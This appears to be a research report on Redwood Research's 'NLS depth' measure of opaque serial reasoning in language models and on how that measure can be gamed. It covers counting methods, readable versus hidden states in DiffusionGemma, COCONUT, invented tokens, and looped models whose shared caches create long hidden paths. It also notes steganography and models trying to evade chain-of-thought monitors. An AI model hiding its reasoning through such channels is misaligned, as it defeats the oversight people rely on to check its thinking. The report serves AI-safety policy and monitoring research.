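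More powerful gates allow shallower circuits. One gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the results and replace a negative total with zero, which would take three steps under Google DeepMind's rules. Gemma's internal numbers have 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value, and the first gate in a long sum can combine four numbers instead of two. Redwood Research also saves steps by calculating rescaling factors in parallel with the next operation and applying them afterwards. The circuit is allowed to round differently from the model, but it must not materially change the model's behaviour. For example, a company can't train a shallower model to match the original's test scores and report the shallower model's depth.

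For a standard transformer, these rules give approximately

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has L = 26, d = 1,152 and S = 32,768. The logarithms round to 11 and 15, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976.

Redwood Research's careful count is 73 steps for each short-window layer, 79 for each of the others and 32 for choosing the output token, for a total of 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954. The formula is only about 1% too high, partly because its errors happen to mostly cancel. It assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, which adds 6 unnecessary steps to each of the 22 short-window layers, but it also misses 3 steps in every layer and all 32 at the output.

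### One model, three scores

Gemma 3 1B therefore has a depth of 4,490, 5,728 or 1,954, depending on who calculates it and how. The highest figure is almost three times the lowest. Redwood Research's gates can do anything that Google DeepMind's can, so for a model like this all three figures are valid upper bounds on NLS depth, though the two higher ones are looser.

This makes it hard to interpret a depth claim that comes without a method. For example, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki's reassurance that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The statement does not include OpenAI's counting method. If OpenAI had counted Astra's steps as carefully as Redwood Research counted Gemma's, but used something like the automatic calculator for GPT-4, a reported ratio of two could correspond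 to a real ratio of nearly six. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but an outsider cannot rule it out.

The choice of GPT-4 as the baseline also matters, because OpenAI released it in 2023 and its later models may not have been deeper. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Pachocki's statement could be accurate even if Astra were two or three times as deep as the models it replaced.

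A legal limit on serial depth would have the same problem. Because every figure is an upper bound, a company can lower its score by searching harder for a shallow circuit, without changing the model. This is legitimate, since the new figure is more accurate. But if a regulator had based the limit on rough counts of older models, the companies with the best analysts could build models up to three times as deep and still comply.

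Redwood Research proposes that companies publish their method, apply it to open models too, and report their own depth as a multiple of an open model's. A company that used a trick to make its own circuit shallower would then have to apply the same trick to the open model. The Gemma figures suggest that this comparison works well, at least for similar designs. The 27B model is 2.60 times as deep as the 1B model by hand and 2.59 times by calculator, and NLS depth's approximate formula gives 2.70. These ratios differ by only about 4%, although the methods' scores differ by a factor of three. Ratios between very different architectures will be less stable, because a shortcut may work for one design and not the other.

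Redwood Research asks for outside verification but suggests that assessors would not need to see the design, and that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims could be enough. These measures would probably catch an invented figure, but they seem less likely to catch an honest counting mistake, which an assessor could find by rerunning the calculation.

### Depth that does no reasoning

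Even a consistent method can produce a misleading figure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has far more NLS depth per layer than most of its competitors because of a minor step that keeps training stable. A standard transformer keeps one list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates it. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, the new model keeps four such lists and mixes them using a four-by-four table of weights. Unrestricted mixing made training unstable, so DeepSeek's engineers require every row and column of the table to add up to one. To do this, the model divides each column by its total and then each row by its total. Adjusting the rows slightly changes the column totals, so the model repeats the process 20 times.

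The 20 rounds must run in order, and together they add 100 steps of depth. The model runs the routine twice in each of its 61 layers, which makes 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200 steps. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it could not be computing a plan. Redwood Research accepts that the high score comes from a flaw in its definition.

However, the routine does not seem to explain all the extra depth. Redwood Research reports that without it, the deepest remaining path is only 25% shorter. The routine runs alongside each layer's main work, so when it is removed, the longest path goes through that work instead. The total falls from at least 12,200 to at least 9,150. For a standard transformer with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's layers and width and a text of a million tokens, the approximate formula gives about 5,400. More than half of the excess therefore remains, and a regulator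 would be going too far in dismissing all of it as an artefact. Some of what remains may come from the model's unusual attention, which compresses earlier tokens and selects among them before using them.

Redwood Research suggests several ways to handle such cases. A company could ask to leave a routine out of the count and justify this by disclosing little more than how much arithmetic the routine does and how many learned parameters it uses. The rules could also let gates take 256-bit values, so that all 16 numbers fit into the two inputs of one gate and the routine counts as a single step. But gates that large could also do the work of small learned parts of a model in one step, so the rules would have to treat learned parameters as inputs, and a bigger table would still not fit. A better measure might weight each path by the amount of arithmetic along it, though nobody has yet worked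 out how.

Exemptions are probably the most practical of these for now. But they make depth somewhat less attractive as a measure, because somebody has to judge each request, and a company close to a limit has a strong incentive to make one. DeepSeek might also be able to avoid the problem. Redwood Research mentions a 2026 paper arguing that the model does not need the 20 rounds, although Redwood has not reviewed the paper closely.

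Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a harder case. According to its model card, *Kimi K3*, 69 of its 93 layers use a technique called Kimi Delta Attention. In ordinary attention, the model keeps a separate record of each earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. Kimi Delta Attention instead compresses the history into a fixed-size summary, which the model carries from token to token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that uses the technique, describes the update. For each new token, the model looks up what the summary holds under that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference, while letting old information fade.

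Kimi K3's updates are linear operations, so a circuit can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in the same way. A million tokens need only about 20 rounds of merging, although each round has some depth of its own. Models of this type usually make the updates one at a time when they generate text, but the definition uses the shallowest circuit, so the parallel method determines Kimi K3's depth. That depth is moderately higher than that of an ordinary transformer of its size, and far lower than that of a true recurrent network, whose depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

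There is no simple argument for leaving out this extra depth. The model has learned to store information in the summary and use it later, so the additional steps could contribute to hidden reasoning. Redwood Research finds Kimi K3 somewhat concerning for this reason, but probably less so than a model with the same depth from more layers. That seems a sensible guess, but only tests of what such models can do without writing out their reasoning could confirm it.

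The question will come up again, because developers are adopting the technique for ordinary commercial reasons. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps all 69 of these layers. The developers of the AliceAI model found that replacing an older, related method with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

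Redwood Research expects clear artefacts like DeepSeek's to be more common than ambiguous cases like Kimi K3, because developers are more willing to accept long sequential loops when each step takes very little compute. It calls this a weak reason. Its stronger reply is that both models' scores are too high by a factor that is small compared with the jump latent reasoning would cause.

### How fast depth is growing

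If companies keep building ordinary transformers, depth will rise slowly. Redwood Research finds that, across open models, NLS depth is roughly proportional to the fourth root of the number of active parameters (the parameters a model uses for each token). A model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep, because developers put most of the growth into width.

Redwood Research turns this into a yearly rate. A well-known rule for efficient training holds that developers should increase training data in proportion to active parameters. Training compute, the total arithmetic used in training, depends on the product of the two, so active parameters grow as the square root of compute and depth as its eighth root. The research group Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. The resulting growth in depth is

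5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

or 22% a year, which means depth doubles every three to four years.

This estimate relies on open models and assumes that companies follow the training rule. Redwood Research acknowledges that depth may grow somewhat faster in the best designs. The Gemma hand counts are consistent with that, since going from 1 to 27 billion parameters multiplies depth by 2.6, while the fourth root predicts about 2.3. Wider use of techniques like Kimi Delta Attention could also raise depth without any growth in model size.

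No open model that reasons in ordinary text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. If Gemma 3 1B, one of the shallowest models mentioned here, took a thousand latent reasoning steps as COCONUT does, its depth would be almost two million, more than a hundred times the 17,000 figure. No plausible difference in counting methods could hide a change of that size. But running a model's layers twice only doubles its depth, and the choice of counting method alone can change a score by more than a factor of two.

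## Which reasoning steps count as readable

The decision about which steps people can read can change a model's depth figure far more than the choice of counting method, which can change it by a factor of three. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports two upper bounds, calculated with the same automatic calculator, for DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that Google released in June 2026. The bound is 28.6 times the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model if people cannot read the states that DiffusionGemma passes from one round of work to the next, and 1.1 times if they can.

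### The DiffusionGemma study

Ordinary models write one token at a time. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens, called its canvas, and revises all of them in repeated rounds until the text settles. This can be faster because a chip that generates one token at a time spends most of its time loading the model from memory while its processors sit idle, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*. Revising 256 tokens at once uses those processors, and Google's *DiffusionGemma The Developer Guide* gives a speed-up of up to four times.

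After each round, the model passes on the readable canvas and, for each position, a list of numbers that nobody can read directly. The model computes this list by averaging the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighting each by the token's current probability. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. If "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the canvas may show only "cat", while the average carries both possibilities into the next round.

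| Model | What counts as readable | Depth bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Every written token | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma | The states between rounds | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma | Only the finished canvas | 608,016 |

The highest figure assumes the model runs the maximum of 48 rounds. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which cuts the figure to about a third, but that is still roughly nine times Gemma 4's.

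Engels and colleagues argue that the blends are readable. They first tested how much of each blend the model needs. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others, which erased any information those tokens held. Scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science did not fall. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position worked equally well.

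They then used 800 prompts from real users to check what the surviving tokens were. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled a word in the final text at that position or within ten places of it, even in the first rounds. The blends therefore seem to consist mostly of guesses about the final text. The top-eight version was less reassuring because, once one word is almost certain, the other seven tokens are close to arbitrary, and the researchers could not rule out that these tokens carry hidden reasoning.

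A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* (2026), found that the single most likely token at each position is nearly enough if the model samples more gently and takes twice as many rounds. In one of the rare exceptions, the researchers asked for a palindrome made of whole words. The canvas at first read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", while the blends gradually gathered probability for "All for one and one for all", which then replaced it. Removing the second phrase from the blends could prevent the switch. The blends therefore influenced the answer in a way that the canvas did not show but that decoding them could have revealed.

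This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma's everyday reasoning does not depend on unreadable information. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because a model that used the discarded information once in ten thousand tasks would get almost the same average score without it. Engels and colleagues concede that their argument is "not airtight". They attribute the result partly to this model's design, which pulls the blends towards the embeddings of real words. They also warn that heavy reinforcement learning could make future models' hidden states more opaque.

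Readable states also don't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. It sometimes wrote the number first, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it. The finished text didn't show this step, so a monitor would also have to read the intermediate rounds, which would be slower and more expensive. In their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, the researchers say they still find it harder to reconstruct how DiffusionGemma reaches an answer than how an ordinary model does.

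Redwood Research counts DiffusionGemma's blends as unreadable. It considers work on interpreting such reasoning worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace a written chain of thought, and it expects the methods to become less effective as models grow. It also expects models with a lot of hidden reasoning to be especially hard to interpret, because they will probably learn to think in less human ways, such as following several lines of thought at once. The DiffusionGemma results can't settle either prediction, because they concern one fairly small model that Google adapted from an ordinary one.

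### Two ways to judge readability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two approaches for deciding whether a point in the computation is an interpretable bottleneck. The study follows the first, which tests whether somebody can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at that point. Researchers set up a task in which they already know some fact about the reasoning, such as whether they had altered the prompt to influence the answer. A reader, usually another AI model, then tries to work out that fact from the content alone.

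A wrong answer is hard to interpret because the content may not include the information. In a stricter test, researchers give a model tasks it can do only by writing out its reasoning, then search for prompts that let it succeed without a monitor noticing what it is doing. So far, models have struggled to avoid detection. But such results don't prove that the reasoning is readable, because a transformer can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect them.

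The second approach is to look at what training rewarded. If developers trained the model to imitate human writing at that point, or to write text that people approve of, its words should mean roughly what they mean to people. The argument weakens as other incentives grow stronger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore rank the half-finished drafts of typical text diffusion models as slightly more readable than the chain of thought of a reasoning model. Developers usually train diffusion models one round at a time to turn corrupted text into human text, so nothing rewards a draft for helping later rounds. Reasoning models also undergo reinforcement learning, which rewards their text for leading to correct answers.

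The first approach gives evidence about how a real model behaves, but only once the model exists. Developers can apply the second before training, but they must judge how strong the competing incentives are. Redwood Research builds on the second approach and replaces most of this judgement with yes-or-no conditions.

### Redwood Research's conditions

In NLS depth, the count restarts only at natural-language-rooted points. A point must meet three conditions to qualify, and Redwood Research also states a fourth that it thinks the other three imply.

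For a reasoning step to count as readable, the model must first have learned to produce human-understandable material at that point. Such material includes code, images, audio and even garbled text from other models' chains of thought. Without this condition, a developer could train a model from scratch to pass itself symbols that never meant anything to people, and those steps would still count as readable.

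The range of possible outputs must not expand after pre-training. Virtually every token must have acquired its meaning in pre-training or have an obvious function, such as marking the end of a text. Otherwise a developer could take an ordinary model and add a private vocabulary, or let the model pass long lists of numbers to itself.

The developer must also not change the model so that it treats its tokens as a different kind of data. Without this requirement, a model could meet the previous condition by writing ordinary English words while using them as a code for its internal numbers.

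Finally, developers must not backpropagate through the tokens. Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, works backwards from an error in the output, calculating how each number along the way should change to reduce the error. In an ordinary language model it stops at each written token, because the model picks tokens by a random draw. If it continued past them, training would reshape their content into whatever helped the next step most, regardless of what it meant to people. Reinforcement learning is allowed because it mostly changes how likely the model is to write each of the texts that pre-training made possible.

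### Where particular designs fall

An ordinary chain of thought meets all the conditions. It still counts as readable after normal training, even if the developer rewards brevity, trains the chain of thought directly or finds that the text has become gibberish.

Developers can also train a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps. This adds no layers and no new kinds of token, so NLS depth stays the same even though an overseer sees less of the reasoning.

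Invented tokens count as unreadable. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes an IBM method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which adds new tokens that start with random meanings. In one example, a model solves a problem about a car journey with 13 symbols, such as AE and BB, instead of eight written steps. In the first stage of training, the model sees a written solution, then the new tokens, then the answer. The researchers block the answer from drawing directly on the written solution, so the model must learn to carry useful information through the new tokens. They then remove the written solutions and train the model to produce the tokens from the question alone.

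The method used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens with comparable performance. Because the new tokens are outside the original vocabulary, the count of serial depth does not restart at each one, so a hundred in a row have a hundred times the serial depth of one forward pass.

Experts disagree about whether blended tokens are readable. Some methods feed a model a weighted average of several likely next words instead of picking one, much as DiffusionGemma does between rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these blends readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training has not changed. They also cite a finding that only a few of the possible lines of reasoning matter in practice. Redwood Research disagrees because a model never encounters averaged words in pre-training and natural language has nothing like them. For a chain of 10,000 blends, the serial depth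 differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two views. The argument about unchanged training does not fully apply to DiffusionGemma, which has learned parameters for processing its blends.

Meta's COCONUT, which feeds its final internal state back into its first layer, breaks two conditions for readability. The states can take far more values than the vocabulary allows, and developers backpropagate through them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow that such states could be readable if training kept them close to the embeddings of real words, but not if training rewarded only solving hard problems.

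A full-bandwidth transformer is easier to mistake for an ordinary model because it writes normal text throughout. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), each written token is combined with the model's final internal state to form the next input. In Gemma 3 1B, a token is a choice among 262,144 options, or 18 bits, while the final state has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. Feeding the state back would therefore increase the capacity of the channel between steps about a thousandfold.

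Wang and colleagues' design sharply increases opaque serial depth, although, as they stress, it does not increase the order of growth of total serial depth. The count of opaque depth restarts at each written token, but the design adds a second path that runs alongside the text and never passes through those tokens. Redwood Research accepts that the text itself may still be readable, but over 10,000 tokens the hidden path is 10,000 times as long as a single forward pass.

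That figure is the longest hidden chain the design permits, and the model may not use it. Wang and colleagues' training covers only one or two consecutive hand-offs of the hidden state, so it does not directly teach a model to reason through thousands of them, although later training might. Even so, the models often wrote shorter reasoning. At one billion parameters, they matched or nearly matched ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, while doing less than 1% more work per generated token.

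Results like these give companies a commercial reason to adopt the design, and other researchers are already developing it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) points to another advantage, that a hidden state can keep several possible continuations open at once. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a version that also feeds back the outputs of individual parts of the model's layers. Training takes more compute because it needs extra passes, but *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that generating each token takes the same compute as in an ordinary transformer.

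A developer could use a natural language autoencoder to translate a latent-reasoning model's hidden states into words and back between steps. The autoencoder is a pair of models: one describes a hidden state in words, and the other reconstructs the state from that description. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the words could become an arbitrary code. If the reconstruction were perfect, the developer could remove the translation without changing the model's behavior. Redwood Research therefore counts the text as unreadable under the condition about different kinds of data.

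Looped transformers raise the same dispute as DiffusionGemma. Redwood Research counts every pass through the loop as opaque. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that looping may force a model to keep its intermediate states close to words, which would make them easier to read than an ordinary model's. If researchers showed this for a particular model, the first approach would support restarting the count at every loop, but the count under Redwood Research's conditions would not change.

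### What the definition costs

Because NLS depth is settled before training, its definition cannot take account of what the model's text is like afterwards. If reinforcement learning turned Gemma 3 1B's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's NLS depth would still be 1,954. Counting 10,000 tokens of that text as opaque would raise the figure to about 19.5 million.

Redwood Research deliberately does not require the text to stay legible. Nobody can predict how much a given training run will garble a model's text, and such a requirement would encourage companies to train the text to look like clear English, whether or not it was honest. Redwood Research also suspects that researchers will find it easier to keep text legible in models with low depth. It is reasonable to leave legibility to a separate check, but a low depth figure is then reassuring only if somebody also checks the finished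 model's text.

Another drawback is that an assessor has to know how the company trained the model. A diagram of the architecture would not show whether developers had backpropagated through the tokens or trained them to encode something else. Redwood Research expects that people can apply the third condition fairly, but admits that unfamiliar architectures would require a good deal of judgement.

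### Two simpler definitions

Redwood Research considers two replacements that would need less judgement. One would count any point as readable if the model passes only a small number of bits through it at a time, and the other would do so if developers do not backpropagate through it. The table applies each rule literally. Its last two columns are partly inference, since Redwood Research does not work through every case.

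| Design | NLS depth | Limit on bits only | Backpropagation ban only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or garbled chain of thought | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Diffusion that passes on only text | Readable | Opaque | Readable |
| Invented tokens | Opaque | Readable | Readable |
| Blended tokens, no extra training | Opaque | Opaque | Readable |
| COCONUT | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
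| Hidden states translated into text | Opaque | Readable | Readable |

A limit on bits is easier to specify formally than NLS depth, and it is stricter about diffusion models that pass on only text. Redwood Research suspects these models will reason less legibly than ordinary models because they revise so many tokens at once. But the limit allows invented tokens, since a symbol from a small private vocabulary carries no more bits than a word. Redwood Research defends the limit by arguing that designs like COCONUT may become useful well before invented tokens do, so it would still cover the designs companies are most likely to adopt. The early evidence is mixed. Ramji and colleagues report that their invented tokens performed about as well as written reasoning, and say that methods based on continuous states had lagged behind written reasoning. Wang and colleagues' results are more favourable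 to continuous states, but both groups' methods are new and neither group tested them on a frontier model.

The rule would also need to account for stored results, because models routinely save intermediate calculations for reuse. One forward pass could compute and save thousands of bits, and the next few thousand passes could do little except read them out. Every pass would stay within the limit, but the model would behave as if there were no limit. Redwood Research suggests limiting the total number of bits relative to the total computation, or limiting how much more computation one token can use than the average. Either rule might wrongly catch some legitimate systems, such as models that control robots in real time, which would need separate treatment.

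A ban on backpropagation targets the process most likely to turn readable content into a private code, but it does not limit how much a model can pass to itself or in what form. A company could also comply and keep hidden states. Wang and colleagues let the training signal flow back through their model's hidden states, which helps the model learn to make them useful. A developer could block that signal and still feed the states back, and the design would count as readable even though just as much hidden information flowed through it. Nobody knows how much this would reduce performance, and Redwood Research thinks designs like COCONUT might work well even without backpropagation between steps. A developer could also use a training method that does not count as backpropagation, and Redwood Research is unsure whether future methods will differ from backpropagation by default. It concludes that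 the ban is useful as part of a definition but should not be the whole of it.

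## Where the measured system begins and ends

Even when people agree on which steps are readable, a depth figure can depend on how much of the computation it covers. A company could report the depth behind one token, a whole answer, or the joint work of a group of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). For an ordinary model that reasons in text, all three figures are the same, because every written token restarts the count. This holds even if the model saves written notes or sends written messages to other agents.

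For other designs, the figures can differ widely. A thousand hidden steps like COCONUT's would raise the NLS depth of a model as shallow as Gemma 3 1B from about 2,000 to two million. A chain of 100 such agents, each passing its hidden state to the next, would reach about 200 million.

Redwood Research applies NLS depth to an AI system, which it defines as a machine learning system deployed to solve a problem. This could be one model answering one prompt, an agent that keeps memories, or a swarm of agents. The system does not include the people and computers that a model interacts with, or the model's training.

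### Loops and stored values

Looped transformers show how easily the figure for one token can mislead. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Huginn, which has eight layers. Two take in the text, four form the loop, and two turn the result into a token. With 32 passes through the loop, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Whether 132 is also the limit for a whole answer depends on what the model stores.

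As a transformer processes a token, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, the layer uses the keys to select which values to draw on. This store, the KV cache, lets the model avoid recalculating the whole text for every new token. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so the cache never carries information from a later layer back to an earlier one.

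Looped models usually keep separate cache entries for every pass, which takes a lot of memory. Ouro-1.4B, an open model that runs 24 layers four times, stores 768 KiB per token, according to *LoopKV* (2026). A 10,000-token text therefore needs about 7.9 GB, almost three times the memory needed for the model's parameters at 16 bits each.

Engineers can save memory by letting passes share entries. Geiping and colleagues gave each token a fixed number of slots and let later passes overwrite earlier ones. An argument that circulated in September 2026 showed what this does to serial depth. Suppose each token gets 10 passes and 5 slots:

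- For the first token, passes 1 to 5 fill the five slots. Pass 6 then overwrites slot 1, pass 7 overwrites slot 2, and so on, until the slots hold the results of passes 6 to 10.
- The second token's first pass reads slot 1, which now holds the result of the first token's pass 6.
- The second token works on that information for five more passes and stores the result in its own slot 1, where the third token's first pass finds it.

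Each new token therefore adds five passes to the longest hidden path. For N tokens with R passes and k slots, where R is a multiple of k, the length in passes is

R + (N − 1)(R − k)

Over 1,000 tokens this comes to 10 + 999 × 5 = 5,005 passes, about 500 times the nominal 10. The model still has to write 1,000 tokens, but they could be meaningless filler, because the path runs through the cache, not the text. In their necessity argument, Korbak and colleagues assume that a transformer has no such path. Redwood Research accepts that sharing the cache this way makes depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

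Small differences in design change the result completely. The table assumes 10 passes per token and 1,000 tokens generated one after another.

| What a new token can read | Longest hidden path, in passes |
|---|---|
| Separate entries for every pass | 10 |
| Five slots, overwritten in turn | 5,005 |
| One slot, overwritten at every pass | 9,001 |
| The previous token's final state, as its own starting point | 10,000 |
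| The first pass's entries, shared with later passes | 10 |

*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) considers the single slot as a way to let some tokens stop looping early. Geiping and colleagues also tried the fourth design and found that it saved Huginn one or two passes per token.

The last row comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (Monea, Ramji and colleagues, 2026). In its design, later passes read what the first pass stored and keep only a short window of their own entries. Information can move from early passes to late ones but never back. With five passes, this cut cache memory by a factor of 4.7 compared with ordinary looping and improved the model's predictions. So developers can save memory without creating the long path. An assessor therefore needs to know which pass reads which entries,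 not merely that passes share a cache.

### Whether models use the longer path

So far, developers have shared caches to save memory, and there is little sign that their models use the extra depth. With four slots per token, Huginn scored 5.86 out of 10 on a conversation test, against about 5.7 without sharing, a difference well within the margin of error. This result mostly shows that sharing did no harm. A harder test might have revealed a large improvement in reasoning if there was one.

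Other models tolerate sharing only after extra training. In *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026) let every pass of a 1.3-billion-parameter model read the last pass's entries. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.8 to about 17,000. After they trained the first pass to work with the last pass's entries, perplexity was 10.79 without sharing and 10.78 with it. In one test, sharing cut the memory in use from 63.8 GB to 21.6 GB, so companies that run looped models have a good commercial reason to adopt it.

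The explanation given for why sharing works is mildly reassuring. In models where it works, the hidden state settles towards a fixed point, so later passes change it less and less. The last pass's entries are then nearly the same as those from a few passes earlier, so the next token gains little extra from reading them. The training also covers only one hand-off, from the last pass to the first, because training on long chains would be too slow.

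But Geiping and colleagues found that on harder questions the state sometimes circled instead of settling, for example at the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette. The reassurance is therefore weakest for the tokens that need the most work. Reinforcement learning on hard problems could also teach a model to use the route. Researchers could test for this by having a model write only filler while it works on long serial problems, with and without the shared cache.

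### The adjustable setting

Whoever runs Huginn also chooses how many passes it makes. Its developers varied the number at random during training, averaging about 32, and it can run with 64. A token goes through 20 layers at four passes and 260 at 64. A company could report the lower figure and later run the same model 13 times as deep without retraining it.

The number of passes can change what the model is able to do. On a set of school maths problems, Huginn solved none with one pass and about 35% with 32. On an easier test of everyday common sense, its score levelled off at about eight passes. It needed more than 16 passes to add several two- or three-digit numbers with any consistency.

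Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who developed NLS depth, raised this problem after OpenAI's chief scientist gave his reassurance about Astra, which reportedly uses looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports Greenblatt's warning that the statement was consistent with a control "currently set to a low depth" that OpenAI could easily turn up. The statement also does not specify whether the depth is for one token or a whole answer. No public evidence shows that Astra has such a control or shares its cache between passes, but the statement does not rule out either.

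A rule on depth therefore has to specify which configuration it covers. If it covers the usual one, a company can reserve the deep setting for its hardest tasks, where hidden reasoning matters most. Redwood Research considers the maximum used in practice the most important figure. An auditor could check it against records of use, but the company could exceed it the day after the audit. A rule based on the maximum feasible setting would be harder to evade, but that maximum is harder to establish because almost any looped model can run for a thousand passes, though most would produce nonsense. Redwood suggests also reporting the greatest depth a company could readily reach with good performance. To find it, an assessor would have to raise the loop count, perhaps after a little extra training, and see where the scores stop improving.

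The choice of models matters too. Redwood Research proposes that companies disclose the rough distribution of depths across all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes used only internally, so that outsiders learn about a new architecture before a company builds its products around it.

The urgency of the dial problem depends on whether many loops are worth running, and the evidence is mixed. The main evidence that they are comes from Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters. Most other models use far fewer loops. Ouro and NVIDIA's Dory-4B both use four. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that Loopie, the largest looped model in the research literature with 20 billion parameters, uses two, although its author relied on an AI model to summarise most of that literature. Monea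 and colleagues found that ordinary looping stopped helping after three passes. At a billion parameters, perplexity was 11.20 with two passes, 11.11 with three and 11.39 with five. Their own design kept improving through five passes, with perplexity falling from 10.75 to 10.32, but several kinds of model became unstable at nine.

Delay and memory use also limit the number of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop makes the user wait longer and normally enlarges the cache. Sharing the cache between loops prevents that growth but not the delay. If companies adopt sharing, they will have one less reason to keep loop counts low, and the path through the cache could become longer both because the cache is shared and because there are more loops. These experiments all used models much smaller than frontier models, so they are weak evidence about what OpenAI or its competitors would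 find worthwhile.

### Memories, weight updates and teachers

Keeping a diary in plain text does not raise an agent's NLS depth, because the diary is readable. If the agent instead saved its internal activations and loaded them in the next session, the hidden path would run through every session. A year of daily sessions would then be 365 times as deep as one. Redwood Research counts this opaque memory in full but worries about it less than about COCONUT, which can take thousands of hidden steps within one answer. Redwood mentions a possible exemption for loops that take only one step a day or a week. Such an exemption would need careful wording. If a thousand copies of a model shared one memory bank, the bank could go through many steps a day even though each copy used it only once.

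Changes to a model's weights can carry hidden information in the same way. Backpropagation carries information from late layers to early ones, so the definition, read literally, would give every trained model an enormous depth. Redwood avoids this by treating training as something the company does to the model from outside, even if training continues after release. Redwood takes the same view of AI systems that write training code or produce training data for other models, provided they do this through readable text.

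Test-time training is different because the model's weights change many times while it works on a single answer. Redwood counts these updates as opaque steps, though it sees room for debate. In the simplest version, dynamic evaluation, the model only trains itself to predict the text it is processing. Redwood thinks a reasonable definition could exempt this version, because nothing trains the model to hide useful information in the updates. Redwood would not exempt versions that use meta-learning, in which developers train the model to make its later updates help it finish the task. That directly rewards the model for storing information in its weights in a form nobody can read.

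Updating a model overnight is training, but updating it every hundred tokens gives it a hidden memory. Redwood does not specify how many updates per answer turn training into hidden memory, so a regulator would have to.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, raises a different problem because measuring the new model doesn't capture the depth of the model it learned from. A company could build a model with extensive latent reasoning, have it write a large amount of text, and train an ordinary transformer on that text. The new model's NLS depth would be that of any ordinary transformer. Redwood deliberately allows this but asks companies to disclose it. It worries that the new model could pick up skills it would not have developed alone, or at least not while people were monitoring its text. It is especially concerned about steganography, which means hiding messages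 in ordinary-looking writing.

The new model would still be unable to carry out long chains of hidden steps, so its low depth figure would be accurate in that respect. But a skill that took a great deal of serial reasoning to discover may take very little to use. If the rule treats low depth as grounds for confidence, it should also take into account the depth of the model's teachers.

### Agents that share internal states

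When agents communicate through internal states, the longest chain of those states determines the group's depth. This works well for a relay, where each agent continues the hidden reasoning of the one before, but badly for agents that run side by side, because depth doesn't reflect how many paths there are. Agents could share parts of their KV caches in worrying ways while depth barely rose, a limitation acknowledged in the disclosure proposal.

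Redwood Research therefore proposes a second measure, the maximum FLOP of an opaque system, which counts all the arithmetic the system performs. An opaque system is one or more models whose interaction does not pass through readable tokens. For example, if agents use 100 billion parameters for each token and process a million tokens each, then each agent performs 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

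| Arrangement | Depth, in forward passes | Largest opaque system, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reasoning in text | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| One agent reasoning in hidden states | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 agents reasoning in hidden states but exchanging text | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 agents reasoning in and exchanging hidden states | About 1 million | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 agents reasoning in text but sharing cache entries | About 1 | Up to 2 × 10²⁰ |

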